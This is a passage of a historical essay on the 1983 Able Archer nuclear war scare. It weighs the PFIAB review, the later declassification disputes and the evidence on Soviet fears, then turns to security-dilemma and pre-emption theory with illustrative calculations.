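Two officials, one of them the director of the warning staff, replied. They called the alert "a worrisome episode" but found nothing in Perroots's memorandum that changed the agencies' strategic judgements. They agreed with him that, without better and faster support from Washington, another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

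The officials also offered an explanation based on Kremlin politics. Andropov might have promised the generals more money and readiness in return for their support, and the KGB might have exaggerated the American threat to help him. The Defense Intelligence Agency also thought leadership instability was the main cause. Soviet leaders could still have been afraid under either explanation. The officials wrote that Soviet concern about a surprise attack had compelled Moscow to consider striking first at the earliest sign of American preparations.

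The reply puzzled PFIAB. The two officials had treated the 1984 and 1988 estimates as if they agreed. They had also credited the 1984 analysts with considering the deaths of three Soviet leaders, although the third, Konstantin Chernenko, died seven months after the last 1984 estimate.

### The board's review of 1990

Perroots's memorandum led PFIAB to investigate what American intelligence knew about the episode, when it knew it and how it interpreted it. Over about a year, the board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Anne Armstrong chaired the board, and Nina Stewart, the acting executive director, reportedly did most of the writing. Jones and colleagues describe the report, dated 15 February 1990, as the only study written with access to all the American intelligence files on the episode.

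The board concluded that the war scare was "real, at least in the minds of some Soviet leaders". It believed Soviet leaders had thought the United States was increasingly likely to strike first, perhaps under cover of an exercise. American analysts had given too little weight to the possibility that Soviet leaders feared this, so the president had received assessments that "understated the risks to the United States". The board was sure of only some of its conclusions about Able Archer itself, and the rest were suspicions.

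| Question | The board's wording |
|---|---|
| Did the exercise worry the Soviet side? | There was "little doubt in our minds" that it did |
| How deep was the worry? | It was "difficult to gauge" |
| Did Soviet forces prepare to fight? | "it appears that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or counterattack" |
| Did Soviet commanders suspect that the exercise was cover for an attack? | They "may have been seriously concerned" |
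| How dangerous was it? | It "could have been extremely dangerous if" Moscow had mistaken American actions for real preparations |
| What had the United States done? | It "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" |

The board stated as fact that the Soviets were worried, said that they appeared to be making preparations, and described the danger only in conditional terms. It did not say that anyone in Moscow had decided to attack, or that war had nearly broken out. The Soviets had gone on an unusual alert without mobilising more widely, and the board suggested this might be because the Kremlin was unsure what the Americans intended.

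The board was less careful in its account of late 1984, where it wrote that "the imminent US nuclear attack", which Moscow had "expected for more than two years", had not come. Nothing in its pages on Able Archer supports saying so definitely that Moscow expected an attack.

### How the board thought analysts should have reasoned

The board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It objected that they were too certain given how little they knew about how the Kremlin made decisions, and that they had chosen one interpretation and explained away the facts that did not fit. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree with it about the 1984 conclusions, and that part of its own confidence came from information that was not available at the time.

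It would have had the analysts set out three possibilities. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop the missiles, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and a failing economy, or sincerely afraid of a first strike. For each, they should have estimated how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it.

The board gave no formula, but a short calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that the fear is genuine, L the harm from dismissing a genuine fear and C the harm from taking a bluff seriously. Caution is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, caution makes sense when p exceeds 1 per cent. An analyst could therefore have thought propaganda by far the most likely explanation and still have advised the president to act as if the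 fear might be real.

A government known to follow this rule would give its rivals a reason to pretend to be afraid, and the 1984 analysts suspected Moscow of doing that to stop the Pershing II. This is a serious objection to giving up the missiles. It matters much less for the precautions the board had in mind, which were to avoid provocative exercises and troop movements that might set off the Soviet warning system. Looking at how much the frightened side was sacrificing, as Casey did, would also have helped to expose a bluff that involved little sacrifice.

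The board added that analysts who insist on a single answer tend to underestimate change and to fall into mirror-imaging. It said it would be "an especially grave error" to assume that future Soviet leaders would know, as Americans did, that the United States was not going to start a world war. The board was warning about whoever might succeed Gorbachev, although it plainly thought that the earlier analysts had reasoned in a similar way. Jones and colleagues instead present this as an error that the agencies had made in the 1980s.

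### How far the board's own evidence reached

The board criticized the analysts for having too little information, but it faced the same shortage. It interviewed American and British officials but no Soviet ones, and recommended that someone interview Soviet officials while Eastern Europe was opening up. Its account of the leaders' beliefs relied on defectors, secret reports and speeches, and Gordievsky is the only defector the public text names as a source for those beliefs. The board did not re-examine each of the Soviet measures that the analysts had explained away in August 1984. It also did not systematically compare American military activity with the Soviet moves that followed, so it could not show which American actions had caused which Soviet reactions. It called its account "plausible" and hoped that others would test it.

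The State Department's historians were more cautious when they reviewed the evidence in 2021. They had no doubt that the Soviet military reacted differently to Able Archer 83 than to earlier exercises, but thought it unclear whether this was because of the circumstances of the time, the wider war scare or a belief that NATO was about to attack. They noted that later accounts seemed to conflate the exercise with the general talk of war prompted by the missile deployments.

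In defending the 1984 estimates, Ermarth maintained that Moscow was not preparing for a confrontation, and nothing in the board's report shows that it was. But the estimates also made a confident judgement about what Soviet leaders perceived, and the analysts had too little evidence for that. Fischer's findings make it even harder to choose among the three possibilities, because the memory of 1941 had fed a fear that the Kremlin also exploited for domestic purposes. The board allowed that each possibility might be partly true.

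### The release and withdrawal of the records

The American journalist Don Oberdorfer revealed in 1991 that PFIAB's report existed, but it stayed secret until October 2015, when a government appeals panel declassified most of the text. The National Security Archive says it first requested the report in 2004 and describes the effort to obtain it as a 12-year fight.

The State Department made Perroots's memorandum public in February 2021 by printing it, with the CIA's reply, in a volume of its official history of American foreign policy. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that Soviet units in East Germany had orders to load nuclear bombs. The printed memorandum is less specific, since Perroots mentioned preparations to use nuclear weapons only in connection with the 4th Air Army in Poland.

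The Archive also wanted the original memorandum. The CIA released a cover letter but blacked out the entire memorandum. According to the appeals court's opinion in *National Security Archive v. CIA*, the agency argued that release would reveal intelligence sources and methods that were still in use or could be used again. The Archive replied that the government had already published the text. American courts can order an agency to release information that it has officially disclosed, but in October 2022 Judge James Boasberg ruled that this did not apply because the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Nat'l Sec. Archive v. CIA* (2022). An appeals court upheld his ruling on 7 June 2024.

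By the time of Boasberg's ruling, the State Department's volume had been offline for months, for what officials called technical reasons. In 2025 the department republished it without the 15 pages that contained Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply. An official told the *Washington Post* that the department removed the pages because of the court rulings and that it did not have to announce the change. The National Security Archive points out that the appeals court had said nothing about removing published pages, and that some of the deleted documents were not involved in the lawsuit. According to the *Post*, this was the first known case of the department removing declassified documents from the series after publication.

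The rulings depended on which agency had disclosed the memorandum, not on whether Perroots was right. The Archive has put copies of the deleted pages online. It has also asked the CIA several times for the 1985 report on Gordievsky's debriefing, but the CIA says it cannot find the report.

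## Did Soviet leaders believe that an attack was coming?

American officials argued about Soviet fears for six years, mostly on American evidence. Historians have since read East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet papers and interviewed retired Soviet officers, and they still disagree. Part of the trouble is that people run together three different claims:

- Soviet leaders feared a war with the United States in the early 1980s.
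- Some Soviet commanders took precautions in November 1983 in case the exercise hid an attack.
- The leadership thought that week that an attack was imminent, and considered striking first.

The claim that there was general fear and the claim that Moscow nearly struck first need separate evidence. Popular accounts often use evidence of general fear to argue that the world nearly ended, while some sceptics refute the claim that Moscow nearly struck first and conclude that there was no war scare at all.

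### A general fear of war

Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee's adviser on the defence industry, remembered the early 1980s as "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period". In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said his department organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Gelii Batenin, who worked for Marshal Akhromeyev on the General Staff, recalled working long hours and said no time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been more tense, though he did not expect war soon. Akhromeyev said in 1990 that in 1983 he had believed the United States was pressing for world supremacy and might start a war to get it, but that he too had felt no immediate threat.

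Ordinary people were also worried. After the Korean airliner was shot down, the KGB in Ukraine secretly reported that some citizens were comparing the situation with 1939–1941. But Soviet leaders had encouraged this mood. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, quotes Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a Kremlin foreign policy aide, admitting that "we scared our own people".

Andropov's reported letter of October 1983 about the fatherland in danger, often cited as a sign of alarm, looks like weaker evidence now that the papers are available. The National Security Archive thinks it has probably found the letter. If so, the head of the KGB signed it rather than Andropov, and it ordered tighter border security, closer surveillance of citizens and more "ideological vigilance". These orders reflect a police state's worries about its own people at least as much as about American missiles.

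Propaganda can explain why citizens were frightened, but not why Central Committee staff stayed up at night. Miles, the most prominent sceptic, accepts that Moscow was tense, but points out that when the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in November 1983, they discussed how the West was pulling ahead, not a surprise attack. So their fear was real, but it was about the years ahead, which fits the timetable of the American build-up.

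### Why did the air units go on alert?

Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert for Able Archer. Historians disagree about the reason. The best Soviet evidence comes from three military men.

On 19 November 1983, eight days after Able Archer ended, the defence minister, Marshal Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". The National Security Archive reads this as a public admission of alarm by a member of the Politburo. But Moscow was still campaigning against the Pershing II missile, and the West German parliament was to vote on it three days later. Ustinov also cited Autumn Forge as a whole, whose large troop movements could look like an invasion, rather than Able Archer.

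Colonel L. V. Levadov reviewed NATO's 1983 exercises in February 1984 for *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, which was confidential at the time. He began with Ustinov's sentence and added that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between training and real preparation for large-scale aggression. His review is better evidence than the *Pravda* article because he was not writing for West European voters. But he attributed the judgement to "Western military observers". In 2018 the National Security Archive suggested that this attribution was cover for a Soviet officer who wanted to criticise his own side. When the National Security Archive (2025) quoted the sentence again, it replaced the attribution with an ellipsis.

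Miles also shortens a quotation from General Yesin of the missile forces. He cites Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not really planning a nuclear strike. In the text published by the National Security Archive, Yesin adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance that a nuclear strike might have been delivered". The full sentence describes superiors who thought they were watching an exercise but raised their readiness in case they were wrong.

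Miles offers other explanations for the alert. Both superpowers routinely raised their readiness when the other held large manoeuvres, and he thinks Moscow also wanted to remind Washington that it was ready. But commanders in East Germany had orders to keep the alert quiet, which makes it less likely that it was meant as a signal. Miles also cites a missile officer's recollection that crews heard an attack was more likely because of the 7 November holiday, not because of Able Archer. The holiday may well explain the missile crews' alert, but it does not explain why the air units went on alert on 2 November, or why American intelligence found the air alert unusually broad compared with those on earlier holidays.

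Miles's main argument is that the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO first simulated strikes, when anyone who feared a real attack should have been most alert. This would be strong evidence if the date were right, but in American intelligence reports from November and December 1983, the alert lasted through the 11th. Miles relies on later histories and Yesin's interview, so the earlier reports deserve more trust.

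### How much Warsaw Pact intelligence knew

Eastern European archives contain calm accounts of NATO's exercises. Miles describes a briefing in which the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the autumn exercises would be much like those of earlier years, with 250,000 troops instead of 410,000. An East German military report set out the script in advance, including the chemical attacks and five days of limited nuclear use. It described the nuclear part as "a function of the exercise's objectives" and not a reflection of how NATO saw the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page on Able Archer.

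None of these papers clearly dates from the week of the exercise. Hoffmann gave his briefing on 14 September, and the Czechoslovak report is from 1984. The East German report with the script is labelled a preview of another exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83. Miles explains that Warsaw Pact officers treated the two exercises as linked and that the report covers both. But Pentagon officials were already reviewing Wintex on 22 March 1983, so a preview of it was probably written at least seven months before Able Archer. If so, the report would show that East German officers understood such exercises, but not how they reacted to Able Archer.

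Having a copy of NATO's plan for the exercise also could not rule out that NATO was using the exercise to hide preparations for an attack. The Soviet army had used exercises as cover before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the KGB had warned its stations that NATO might do the same.

Batenin gave a better reason for confidence, saying that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Vladimir Kryuchkov of the KGB supported this account. The monitoring would have helped the General Staff tell an exercise from a real attack, but only after the order had gone out, and NATO had changed its message formats that year.

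The Stasi also had a spy inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, Rainer Rupp, who reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. In 2015 he gave a more frightening account, saying that the Soviets were "completely convinced" that Able Archer was cover for a real strike. Nate Jones quotes this statement in *War Scare*, his exchange of letters with Gordon Barrass, who advises taking it with "a good pinch of salt". Rupp could read NATO's papers but knew the mood in Moscow only through his handlers, so he is a much better witness to what NATO was doing than to what Soviet leaders believed. The historian Vojtech Mastny, a sceptic about the near miss, warns that Stasi officers shredded many papers in 1989 but kept those that made their agents look competent or cast them as peacemakers.

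### Gordievsky's telegram

The story that Moscow thought an attack might have begun comes from Oleg Gordievsky. Miles traces it through a 1988 book based on Gordievsky's recollections, two books Gordievsky wrote with Christopher Andrew, and his memoirs. All four rely on Gordievsky's memory, so they don't corroborate one another.

Gordievsky published the text of the KGB's 5 November telegram to London, but no one has found the urgent telegram he remembered from 8 or 9 November. The National Security Archive (2013) notes that its timing would fit the exercise well, since NATO's staff requested and simulated their first nuclear strike on those two days.

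The telegram seems to fit Able Archer, but by Gordievsky's own account it was about an alert at American bases. It implied that the countdown to a first strike was one of several possible explanations for the alert. Another is that American bases had tightened security after the October bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. A KGB officer could have reported the tighter security as an alert without having heard of Able Archer.

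Some of the objections to Gordievsky are weaker than they look. Miles notes that KGB officers in Washington do not remember the telegram, but Gordievsky said it went to stations in Western Europe. Akhromeyev called his revelations "self-serving falsifications" and said the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer its secrets. The second point is a good reason to doubt Gordievsky on what the military leadership thought, but the KGB could send its own officers a telegram without knowing those secrets.

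Gordievsky's account is fairly accurate where historians can check it. The National Security Archive found the text of the May 1981 speech by Andropov that he had described, though the text does not mention the joint operation with military intelligence that he remembered. Kryuchkov told the Stasi in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad had to report every two weeks, which matches Gordievsky's papers. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, thinks the KGB passed on rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread them. Even if Kramer is right, some alarming reports were circulating.

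It therefore seems likely that KGB headquarters sent its stations some kind of worried query. A query from one intelligence service would be weak evidence of what Andropov or Ustinov believed. Gordievsky himself seems to have taken it calmly. According to Miles, he later described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

### The Politburo and the sickbed

The Politburo first met after Able Archer on 15 November and dealt only with domestic business, including choosing members for the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. On 24 November it discussed the economy and whether East Germany's leaders would resent Moscow's better relations with West Germany. It also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft if it strayed into Soviet airspace. Miles, who takes these details from Kramer's research, doubts that leaders who had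 just feared a surprise attack would have behaved like this. Panicked leaders would have been particularly unlikely to make the decision about aircraft.

The National Security Archive replies that the real decisions were made elsewhere. Andropov was gravely ill and had not appeared in public since August. According to his biographer Roy Medvedev, he called advisers, generals and Politburo members to his hospital bed. Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, remembered him as "fully engaged" in leading the country and its defence.

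Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits during the exercise. When the airliner was shot down in September, the Politburo held an emergency meeting without Andropov, so his illness did not stop it from discussing a crisis. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member close to Andropov, said the Politburo never discussed the exercise.

Miles also argues that a pre-emptive strike required the Politburo's involvement. That is less certain, because PFIAB thought the General Secretary could act alone in an emergency. A few men could therefore have discussed a strike without putting it on any agenda. The Russian archives that might settle the matter, especially those of the KGB and the General Staff, remain largely closed.

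Closed archives are a reason to keep looking, but they are not evidence that the discussion happened. It is missing from the minutes, and Miles also found no mention of Able Archer in a long list of Russian memoirs and biographies, many of which discuss the airliner. A politician's memoirs could easily omit a regional air alert, but it is harder to believe that several people considered starting a nuclear war and none of them left any record of it.

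Soviet forces had plans to strike first. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015) cites a 2005 interview in which General Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, said the plan was to attack pre-emptively when tension first rose in a crisis, and to be the first to use nuclear weapons. He dismissed the foreign minister's assurances: "Gromyko may have said one thing, but the military had other ideas." Such plans made a mistaken belief that war was coming more dangerous, but they do not show that Soviet leaders held that belief in November 1983. The National Security Archive, which takes the more alarmed view of the war scare, conceded in 2018 that there was no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

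### What the officers said later

Interviewers asked senior Soviet officials whether they had expected an imminent attack, and almost all said no. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered "frightening situations" in 1983 but no immediate threat. He thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, said there was no real fear of a nuclear attack. Vladlen Smirnov, then deputy head of intelligence for the Soviet Northern Fleet, called Able Archer "just a typical exercise".

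Jones and his colleagues object that the interviewers may have used the wrong name. In 1990 Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but he told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that Autumn Forge and Reforger were NATO's most dangerous exercises. Some denials may therefore mean only that interviewees did not recognise an English code name. Yet Levadov used the name Able Archer in his article three months after the exercise, so General Staff analysts knew it. And if Akhromeyev mainly feared Autumn Forge and Reforger, his main worry was a large army assembling in Europe rather than a nuclear strike hidden behind a headquarters exercise.

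Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said that Able Archer never came to his attention. But his subordinate Sergei Tarasenko said that Kornienko showed him a KGB paper in late 1983 about American preparations for a first strike. Kornienko's denial covers only the exercise, so both men could be telling the truth if the KGB's warning had nothing to do with it.

Danilevich, Batenin and Akhromeyev said that they did not expect an attack, and their statements deserve considerable weight. Retired generals may not like to admit that they were afraid, and some despised Gordievsky as a traitor. But these three spoke freely about how tense the period was, which they would probably have denied too if they had wanted to hide their fear.

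### How far apart are the historians?

Jones and Barrass disagree less than the titles of their books and articles suggest. Jones has written that the Soviets mistook the exercise for the prelude to an attack, but in *War Scare* he argues more carefully that the odds of war through miscalculation may prove worse than we now know. Barrass replies that many Soviet people were scared, "some even fearing the worst", but that Andropov, Ustinov, the General Staff and military intelligence did not expect a first strike during Able Archer. He reasons that a surprise attack would have begun with Pershing IIs, which had not arrived. This only partly supports his case, since missiles from American submarines could already hit the Soviet Union with little more than 15 minutes' warning.

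Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar of military strategy, called the episode a "nuclear crisis" in the title of a 2013 article and argued that Soviet anxiety had rational grounds. The early-warning satellites were unreliable, the command system might be too slow to pass on a launch order, and new American weapons were accurate enough to destroy that system. Yet Miles counts him among the scholars who used Eastern archives and reached less alarming conclusions than those who relied on Western ones. The two descriptions are compatible, since a scholar can explain why Moscow felt exposed without claiming that it expected an attack that week.

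Historians have learned more from recently released records about Soviet forces than about Soviet leaders. The order to prepare nuclear weapons in Poland, public since 2021, strengthens the case that commanders took serious precautions. Miles counters that Perroots, the American officer who reported it, changed his mind about the danger only when he learned of Gordievsky's telegram. But after the exercise Perroots had also learned about the alert in Poland and the halt in flying, which are evidence that does not depend on Gordievsky.

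At least one recent account of a near miss also goes further than the documents support. In *Closer than Cuba* (2026), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, the former US Air Force intelligence officer Brian Morra said that American analysts had seen Soviet missiles leave their garrisons and, in some cases, receive nuclear warheads. His account matters because he was working in Washington at the time. However, he was speaking more than forty years later, and CIA officials wrote in 1989 that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on alert with the air units.

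### The false alarm of 26 September

Six weeks before Able Archer, Soviet officers had to decide whether an American attack was already under way. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow showed a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. These were false alarms from Oko, a satellite system in service for about a year, which had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

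The duty commander, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they had a plan to fire the Soviet missiles before an attack landed. He could not launch anything himself. Petrov reasoned that the United States would begin a war with hundreds of missiles, not the five reported. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars had found nothing.

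Accounts differ on how Petrov responded to the alarm. Miles, drawing on Petrov and on General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence forces, writes that Petrov dismissed it at once and that the General Staff immediately agreed. Morra said on SpyCast that small groups of missiles kept appearing for about half an hour, and that Petrov delayed his report because he feared his superiors' reaction.

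Miles takes the false alarm as evidence that the military did not seriously expect an attack, because frightened commanders would have challenged Petrov. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, is more cautious. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how strong a "match" Able Archer was. If Warsaw Pact officers knew it as a yearly exercise, it was a weak match, and we can learn little from the absence of war about how they would have handled a real scare. Torigian thinks the Petrov incident is "arguably more revealing" about stability in a crisis, if the officers doubted their satellites because they thought an attack politically unlikely.

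That condition may not hold, because Petrov's main reason concerned the number of missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that a very frightened officer puts the chance of an American attack on a given night at 1 in 1,000, that a real attack would look like five missiles only 1 time in 100, and that the faulty system falsely shows five missiles on 1 in every 1,000 nights without an attack. Over a million nights, he would expect 1,000 attacks, 10 of which would appear as five missiles, and about 1,000 false alarms. When he sees five missiles, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 per cent.

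If the same fault had shown hundreds of missiles, as 90 per cent of real attacks would, the officer would have expected 900 real attacks against about 1,000 false alarms, a roughly 47 per cent chance that the attack was real. So a frightened General Staff could have dismissed a warning of five missiles as easily as a relaxed General Staff, and we cannot tell from its quick agreement with Petrov whether it was frightened.

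Torigian is right that a screen showing missiles in flight was a stronger test than an annual autumn exercise. But the lesson depends on whose account is correct. If the General Staff agreed with Petrov at once, two levels of command rejected a false alarm that happened to be easy to doubt. If Petrov held back his report because he feared his superiors, the system passed the test partly because he did not trust it.

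### How well does the evidence support each claim?

There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared war in general, although propaganda inflated that fear. The evidence comes from private conversations, secret military measures and retired officials who otherwise rejected the near-miss story.

Some commanders probably took precautions in case Able Archer hid an attack. The air alert began with the exercise and was due to end with it, commanders tried to keep it quiet, and it included preparations to use nuclear weapons. Yesin described this mixture of confidence and doubt. The commanders' motive is uncertain because nobody has published the Soviet orders, and the same steps could have come from a new training programme or a habit of matching NATO's exercises.

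There is very little evidence that Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent and considered striking first. The claim depends on a missing telegram that, even by Gordievsky's account, presented a first strike as only one possibility. The known Politburo records and the officers' recollections are evidence against it. A note from Andropov's bedside or a General Staff log could still change this conclusion, but the danger historians can document so far came from armed aircraft and worried commanders in East Germany and Poland, not from a decision in Moscow to start a war.

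## How does arming make a rival fear attack, and how much of 1983 does this explain?

### The security dilemma

The Soviet commanders who armed their aircraft in November 1983 were guarding against an attack that NATO did not intend to make. NATO's leaders knew this, but nobody in Moscow could be sure of it. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described this predicament in the early 1950s, writing that a government knows it means no harm but cannot prove it to others, and rarely notices how threatening its own weapons look to them. John Herz, a German-born political scientist in the United States, had recently named the problem the security dilemma. He reasoned that states have no common authority to protect them, so each gathers power to be safe. This makes its neighbours less safe, so they gather more power too.

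Britain before 1914 is a good example. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. British statesmen saw that a strong German fleet would endanger them but often overlooked how their own fleet threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

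Ronald Reagan was similarly puzzled a week after Able Archer. In a diary entry that the National Security Archive quotes, he called the Soviets "so paranoid about being attacked" and wondered what they had that anyone would want. But he concluded that somebody should tell them no one in Washington meant to attack.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is much worse in some conditions than in others. It depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together these give four situations:

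| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | States alarm one another, but both sides can probably be secure. |
| **They can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay. | The safest case. An aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. |

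Nuclear weapons complicate this because no defence can stop them, but Jervis thought they had much the same effect as a strong defence. If enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker, attacking makes no sense, and the state can ignore most of what its rival builds. Accurate weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles threaten this balance. He preferred submarine-launched missiles, which were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines. He thought the most dangerous nuclear world was one in which each side relied on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons, and both sides understood this.

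The Pershing II moved Europe somewhat closer to that world. It was accurate enough to destroy command posts, and close enough to the front that Warsaw Pact forces could hope to destroy it first. Soviet planners also could not tell its purpose from its design, because NATO wanted it to reach Soviet soil to deter an attack, and an attacker would have wanted the same reach. But such a small force would have given an attacker a real advantage only if killing the Soviet leaders prevented retaliation.

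### Does arming provoke a rival or deter it?

When two states that want only security arm against each other, each can take the other's precautions as proof of hostility. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article about his theory, explains that this spiral can fuel competition even when neither state wants to expand. In such cases, restraint and reassurance make both sides safer.

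Many supporters of the new missiles took the opposite view, that firmness deters attack and weakness invites it. A state that wants to expand will see restraint as a sign that it can safely demand more. Jervis also took this possibility seriously. He noted that other states may see weakness in a great power's retreat when they would not see it in a small power's, and he asked whether a state that failed to respond to a build-up would invite "predation".

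The right policy therefore depends on what the rival wants, and a state cannot reliably infer that from the rival's weapons. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain was rightly suspicious, and asked why Germany wanted more arms when it was already too strong for anyone to attack. Forty years later Soviet analysts applied the same reasoning to the American MX and D-5 missiles and reached the wrong conclusion.

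NATO had some evidence for the deterrence view. The Soviet SS-20 force kept growing during the Geneva talks, before any new American missiles had arrived in Europe. Soviet leaders may have wanted the SS-20s for safety, but NATO's delay in deploying did not persuade them to stop adding more.

Jervis himself came to doubt that the security dilemma explained the Cold War as a whole. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned when he realised Jervis was arguing this. If the two superpowers wanted incompatible things, reassurance would not have ended their rivalry. But they also shared an interest in avoiding a nuclear war, and either could misread the other's precautions as preparations for one.

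Both views could apply to the same event. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the American defence secretary, wrote a memorandum about a nuclear exercise called Night Train 84. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote that a worldwide nuclear exercise could show "strength of purpose", but warned that others could take it as a sign that the United States intended to use its weapons.

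### When would a frightened leader strike first?

Suppose a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears multiply, turning a small initial danger into a large one.

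In the later book chapter *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1980) gave each of two players a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for surprising the other, −0.5 for being surprised and 0 if both attack at once. Each player also has a known chance of attacking when he should not, through madness, error or a hidden preference for war. A player then does better to wait as long as the other's chance is below 0.5. If it is 0.2 for both, both wait, and neither has reason to worry about the other's worry. If it is 0.8 for one of them, the other should attack, and the first, foreseeing this, will attack too. Between calculating players, therefore, fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain.

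If two nervous people each become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, and each can see the other's fright, the danger can rise step by step. Two air forces that each raise their readiness whenever the other does could behave this way, even if no commander is irrational.

A simpler calculation shows what a new missile might change. Suppose that a leader expects to lose F if he strikes first, because the enemy will still retaliate, and R if he waits and the enemy strikes. If he waits and no attack comes, he loses nothing. Let p be the chance he gives to an attack. Waiting then costs him pR on average, while striking costs him F whatever the enemy had planned. He should strike only if pR is greater than F, or in other words if

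p > F/R

Suppose a leader expects to lose 90 if he strikes first (F), 100 if he suffers a surprise attack (R), and nothing if he waits and no attack comes. Striking first makes sense only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If the enemy then deploys a missile that would make a surprise attack worse, R might rise to 120. With F still at 90, the threshold falls to 90/120, or 75 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have weighed such losses, or whether they would have calculated at all.

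Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His example was a plan to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy most of these missiles in a surprise attack, so the missiles would do little to discourage one. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, which would lower Moscow's critical risk. They would also make such a strike more attractive to Washington, so Moscow might think it more likely. American leaders who realised this would have more reason to fear a Soviet strike, and Moscow might then fear an American one even more. Ellsberg favoured weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines.

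The missiles of 1983 only partly fitted his example. Crews could drive the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles out of their bases and hide them, which would have made a Soviet first strike less effective and so raised F as well as R. If F had risen from 90 to 108 while R rose to 120, the threshold would have stayed at 90 per cent. The Pershing II therefore made pre-emption more tempting only if Soviet planners expected to destroy most of the missiles before NATO could disperse them.

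Ellsberg also allowed for a leader who expects peace to go badly. If peace brings a loss of W, the threshold becomes (F − W)/(R − W). With F at 90, R at 120 and W at 30, the threshold falls from 75 to about 67 per cent. This matters for Moscow, where officials feared the West was pulling ahead. Their pessimism was a motive for preventive attack, but it could also have made them more willing to pre-empt in a crisis.

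Leaders can genuinely fear an attack and still be far from launching one themselves. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 in a calm year and 1 in 20 during a scare. His estimate has risen fiftyfold, but at 5 per cent it is still far below the 75 per cent threshold for launching. Even the fearful analyst in the RYaN example, whose estimate reached 49 per cent after one set of warning signs, should wait. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 75 per cent changes the decision only for someone whose estimate lies between the two, and there is no evidence that any Soviet leader's did in November 1983.

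A leader needs much less fear to justify precautions than to justify an attack. Suppose that arming some aircraft adds a loss of 0.5 but would reduce the loss from a surprise attack from 120 to 100. If p is the probability of a surprise attack, arming is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 0.5, which means when p is above 2.5 per cent. A leader who believes that the probability is 5 per cent should order the alert but not the attack. Soviet commanders seem to have done something close to this during Able Archer. The risk is that the other side sees the alert and raises its own estimate of the probability of attack.

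### What the CIA thought the missiles had changed

The best evidence on how the new missiles affected Soviet thinking about pre-emption is a CIA study from June 1986, *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation*, which is based on secret Warsaw Pact military writings and on exercises. Soviet officers placed great value on striking first, but they were not confident they could detect NATO's preparations for a nuclear strike, so they would have had to rely heavily on their expectations of when NATO would use nuclear weapons.

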